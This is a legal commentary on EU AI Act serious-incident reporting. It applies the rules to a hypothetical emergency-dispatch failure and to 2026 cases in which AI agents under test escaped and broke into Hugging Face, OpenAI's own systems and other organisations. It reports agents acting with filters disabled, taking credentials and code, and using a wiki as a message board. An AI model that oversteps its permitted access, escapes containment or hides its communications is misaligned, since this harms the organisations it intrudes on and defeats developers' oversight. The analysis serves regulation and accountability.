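Suppose the AI system that ranks emergency calls runs on another company's general-purpose model. In March 2028 an update to the model makes the system misunderstand callers with a strong regional accent. The system puts a call about a house fire low in the queue, and a resident dies. The system first went on sale in January 2028, so Article 73 applies.

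| Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| The fire service, as deployer | The system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Immediately, which the Commission reads as within 24 hours |
| The system's provider | The market surveillance authority | Within 10 days of learning of the death as a serious incident |
| The market surveillance authority | The Commission | Immediately |
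| The model's provider | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the Code, within 10 days of learning of its model's involvement |

Neither Article 73 nor Article 55 requires the system's provider to tell the model's provider about the death. The Code requires signatories to make such reports easier, but it cannot oblige their customers to send them. A customer may not want to admit a problem to its supplier, or may not realise that the update caused the problem. The Commission could therefore learn of the death weeks before the company whose model contributed to it. The AI Office should pass such information on to the model's provider, because the same update may be running in hundreds of other products.

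A company that makes both the model and the high-risk system has both duties. In some cases, the 2026 amendment redirects the Article 73 report to the AI Office, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* also notes. In those cases, the company would have to send the same office two reports about the same death. One document could probably serve for both if it contained everything each requires.

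Article 55 has no equivalent of the exceptions in Article 73(9) and (10). If a fault in a general-purpose model made a safety system destroy a power grid's transformers, the safety system's provider would not have to report it under the Commission's draft, even though it knows the grid better than the model's provider does. The model's provider would still have to report, within two days if it had signed the Code.

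Article 55 also covers harm from applications that are not high-risk. The provider of the AI recipe app that recommended a poisonous mushroom does not have to report the user's death under Article 73, but if the app runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider must report the death once it learns that its model was involved. For many deaths linked to chatbots and other consumer products, Article 55 is therefore the only part of the Act that could require a report.

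The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. Few app developers use nearly that much computation, so the duty to report will normally stay with the original company.

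A company outside the EU can avoid that role by clearly excluding use of its model on the EU market. If a developer nevertheless builds the model into an app and sells it in the EU, the Commission considers the developer to be the model's provider. A small app company could then have to send reports to the AI Office about a model it did not train and whose internal workings it may know little about.

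## Were the AI laboratory break-ins of 2026 serious incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in probably caused none of the four harms in Article 3(49). OpenAI very likely still had to report it under the Code, which it has signed, because the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It is much less certain whether the Act itself required a report, partly because OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved.

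### What the agents reached

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the attack came from its own agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. For the test, researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

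OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to the summary in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

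Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. By early September it had disclosed a fourth break-in. The legal debate has mostly been about OpenAI, which formally reported the Hugging Face case to the AI Office.

### The four limbs

Limb (a) does not apply to the Hugging Face case. In July, Arnold and Llerena described "limited monetary harm and no physical injury", and no later account mentions an injury.

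Under limb (b), Hugging Face might count as critical infrastructure, because the CER Directive covers cloud computing and Hugging Face stores models and rents out computing power to run them. But it would also have to be necessary for an essential service, which is doubtful for most of its customers. The disruption would also have to be irreversible, but a company can replace stolen credentials and rebuild a server that an intruder controlled, and there is no sign of a lasting outage.

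Limb (c) is the most arguable. Constantin's list of what the agents reached does not include users' personal data. But the agents probably obtained some personal data, because code repositories usually record the names and email addresses of the programmers who worked on them. Those are personal data under the GDPR.

Unauthorised access to personal data does not prove that anyone infringed the GDPR. In a December 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not in itself show that the victim's security was inadequate. Hugging Face may therefore have complied with the GDPR.

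OpenAI might have infringed the GDPR instead, since companies need a legal basis for collecting personal data. It could reply that it never decided to collect any, so it was not a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Article 3(49) requires an infringement but does not specify whose, so an infringement by either company would meet the requirement.

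Another argument relies on copyright. The Charter protects intellectual property, and EU law generally forbids copying software without permission. If the agents copied Hugging Face's private code in the EU, they arguably led to an infringement of obligations that protect a fundamental right. This reading of limb (c) is very broad, because it could make every unauthorised download by a model a serious incident. The argument also fails if the copying took place only on American servers.

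Limb (d), which covers harm to property, is a poor fit for the break-in. Even if "property" includes data, Hugging Face still had its code after the agents copied it. The company presumably spent money on investigation and repairs, but purely financial loss is a weak basis for claiming harm to property. The question would have been harder if the agents had deleted datasets that had no backup.

### Does an attack by a model count as a cybersecurity breach?

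The AI Office's additional category for models, serious cybersecurity breaches, fits these events much better than any part of the Act's definition. But the model guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and it is unclear whether that includes a model's attack on someone else.

The narrow reading starts from the phrase's pairing of the model with its physical infrastructure. A server room can only be the target of a breach, which suggests that the model is meant as a target too. Article 55(1)(d), which the Commission cites in support of the category, also concerns the security of the provider's own model.

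The broad reading is slightly better. "Related to" is a loose phrase, and the Commission's own example of self-exfiltration is something a model does. The Commission also relies on the duty to manage systemic risks. Under the Code, cyber offence, meaning the use of models in attacks, is one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. It would be odd if a company had to assess that risk but did not have to report it when it materialised.

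The choice between the two readings may not matter for OpenAI. The agents also breached OpenAI itself, so if the cloud infrastructure they reached stored or ran OpenAI's models, the event is covered even on the narrow reading. The choice could matter more for Anthropic, because the published accounts describe access to other organisations' systems, not to Anthropic's own.

The Code requires only that the model was involved, and the Hugging Face breach was surely serious. Many companies download models from the platform, and an intruder with control of a production server and valid credentials might have been able to tamper with what those companies install.

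The Code is stricter here than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under those laws, and propose that model theft and loss of control be reportable even when nobody is harmed. Their conclusion does not cover the EU's rules, which they mention only as a future source of information for American authorities.

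### Does the Act cover a model before release?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that a company becomes a "provider" of a model by placing it on the market. The duty to report incidents therefore seems to depend on a release.

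Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped during development. The second point is convincing because Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody intended to supply these agents to Hugging Face.

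The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this helps the Commission very little, because an accident during a laboratory test does not fit the Act's definition of such testing. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act.

A Commission official gave a different reading, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews noted that the break-in affected customers in the EU, and reported that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

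The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one. Nothing in Article 2(8) makes the exclusion depend on whether the test had effects elsewhere. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but Hugging Face did not "use" the output of the agents that attacked it. The official's test would also make the answer depend on where the victims are. Under that test, if Claude had entered the systems of three American companies with no European customers, regulators would have nothing to enforce, however dangerous the behaviour.

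### Better arguments for covering OpenAI's case

The Commission has stronger arguments than the one about the effect on the market. The simplest is that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market, so it does not clearly cover a new test of a model that customers can already use. OpenAI might answer that the tested version lacked the usual filters and was never for sale. But the Commission counts everything from one large pre-training run as a single model, so switching off a filter would hardly create a new one.

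Constantin writes that the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because a serious incident can follow "indirectly" from a model's malfunction or, under the Code, from its involvement. It would therefore be enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to have contributed to the attack, even if it was not the main cause. It would not be enough for it to have run alongside the other model without affecting the result.

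Whether the exclusion applies also depends on the unreleased model's pre-training run. The exclusion would not apply if OpenAI built the model from the same run as one already on the market. A model from a new run would be a separate model that had not yet reached the market. The same reasoning could help OpenAI if GPT-5.6 Sol shared a pre-training run with a model old enough for the transition period.

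Several passages in the Act suggest that legislators wanted to cover development as well:

- Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use.
- Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use".
- Recital 97 provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

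These passages support the Commission's position but do not settle it. Recital 97 also repeats that the obligations apply once a model is on the market and that the definition should not cover models used before then solely for research, and a recital cannot override an article. The references to development may mean only that a company already selling a model must also manage the risks of developing it further. That reading would cover GPT-5.6 Sol but not an entirely new model.

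Internal use is a partial exception. Recital 97 exempts a model used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does count as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that writes code for a company's public chatbot might therefore be covered. The Commission could make the same argument about a test that exposed Europeans' personal data, but the guidelines concern a model that a company has put to work, and the Act separately excludes testing.

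The Code is clearer. In Commitment 9, signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to a recital, includes development before a model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic could still argue that a research prototype is not yet a "model", because the Code's glossary defers to the Act's definitions. That reading would make the recital's reference to development before release nearly meaningless, at least for incident reporting, so it is unlikely to persuade the AI Office.

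### Why the next break-in might not be reportable

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The case for applying the Act to the Hugging Face break-in depended partly on luck, because a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. Suppose that in 2027 a laboratory tests a model from a new pre-training run, and the model breaks into a Lyon hospital's computers and copies patients' files without any released model taking part. Limb (c) would be much easier to argue than it was for Hugging Face, because patients' health data would have been exposed. But the arguments based on GPT-5.6 Sol would be unavailable, and the laboratory would have a good case that the Act did not yet apply to its model.

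On Scannell's reading, Article 55 would not require a report even if the intrusion disabled a ventilator and a patient died, because the exclusion removes the test from the Act altogether. That result is hard to accept as policy, which is the strongest reason for a court to read the exclusion as covering the test itself but not the harm it does to outsiders. A court might well prefer that reading, but it would be filling a gap that legislators did not foresee. Scannell similarly says that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during testing.

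A laboratory that had not signed the Code would be in the best position to refuse to report a break-in, because it would not have promised to report incidents across a model's whole lifecycle. The hospital would probably have to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR, but it might know nothing about the model.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell may grow. Companies often test their most capable models with fewer safeguards, so a model's release is a poor starting point for a duty to report. The clearest remedy would be an amendment to the Act stating that Article 55(1)(c) covers harm to third parties during development.

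### What OpenAI reported, and what it did not

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI presumably did so by 21 July, when it acknowledged its role. A bilateral notice is not necessarily a formal report under Article 55, and the AI Office has not published any such report.

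If OpenAI first learned of its models' involvement when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, the Code's five-day deadline ended on 21 July, and the notice was on time. Constantin reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, and that on 27 June staff decided a second alert did not justify stopping the test. These earlier warnings concerned the models' escape, so they would not have started the five-day period for an attack on Hugging Face. They are more relevant to whether OpenAI managed the risk properly.

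Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* of 18 September reports that two other incidents did not lead to a formal report. In one, independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation, and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. In the other, agents used a German-language wiki as a message board.

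Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki as a serious incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says that it did, and that the Commission confirmed this. Euractiv, which covered the same Commission warning that incident reporting is not just a "tick-box", says that OpenAI did not report the wiki. Euractiv is probably right, because it distinguishes the wiki from the Hugging Face report, and a Commission spokesperson spoke to it directly about OpenAI's reporting.

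Hennis's legal analysis does not depend on who is right. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026), Hennis finds that property is the only arguable limb of the four in the definition, and that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages is far from "serious harm". But Hennis considers that the Hugging Face breach fits the Act's framework. So although the headline might suggest otherwise, Hennis does not doubt that OpenAI owed a report about that breach.

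| Incident | Any of the four harms? | Serious cybersecurity breach under the Code? | Formal report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not, unless there was an infringement under limb (c) | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests | None reported | Probably, depending on what Claude reached | Not confirmed, although Anthropic informed the Commission |
| RubyGems | None reported | Only if the agents got in | No |
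| German wiki | Probably not | Doubtful | No, according to Euractiv |

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, because it reported only what seems to be its worst known case. But on the published facts, the narrow reading may be correct. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw is only a near miss, so it would not need its own report. If the agents did enter RubyGems' protected systems, OpenAI would find it much harder to justify not reporting that case.

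Timing would also affect any fine, because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It would be difficult to fine OpenAI for sending a report a few days late in July. It would be easier to fine a provider for a report that was due in the spring and still missing in September, because the omission continued after the Commission gained that power.

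### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Huxiu reported more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests went to the industry generally, so they do not by themselves show that the Commission suspected any one company.

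The Commission's tone sharpened on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be of limited use against a model that is unavailable outside the company.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On the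 same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, about models escaping their developers' control.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. Its questions included how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission does not assume every incident has been reported to it. The question about location fits the official's view that the Act applies once an escape affects the EU market.

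On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

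Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That case would rest on Article 55(1)(b), which mentions development. The Commission could then try to fine OpenAI without proving that the Hugging Face break-in was a serious incident or that the company reported it late, but it would still have to overcome the exclusion for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that point before any fine, because an implementing regulation in force since 10 August (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) gives companies access to the Commission's file and lets them reply in writing to its preliminary findings.
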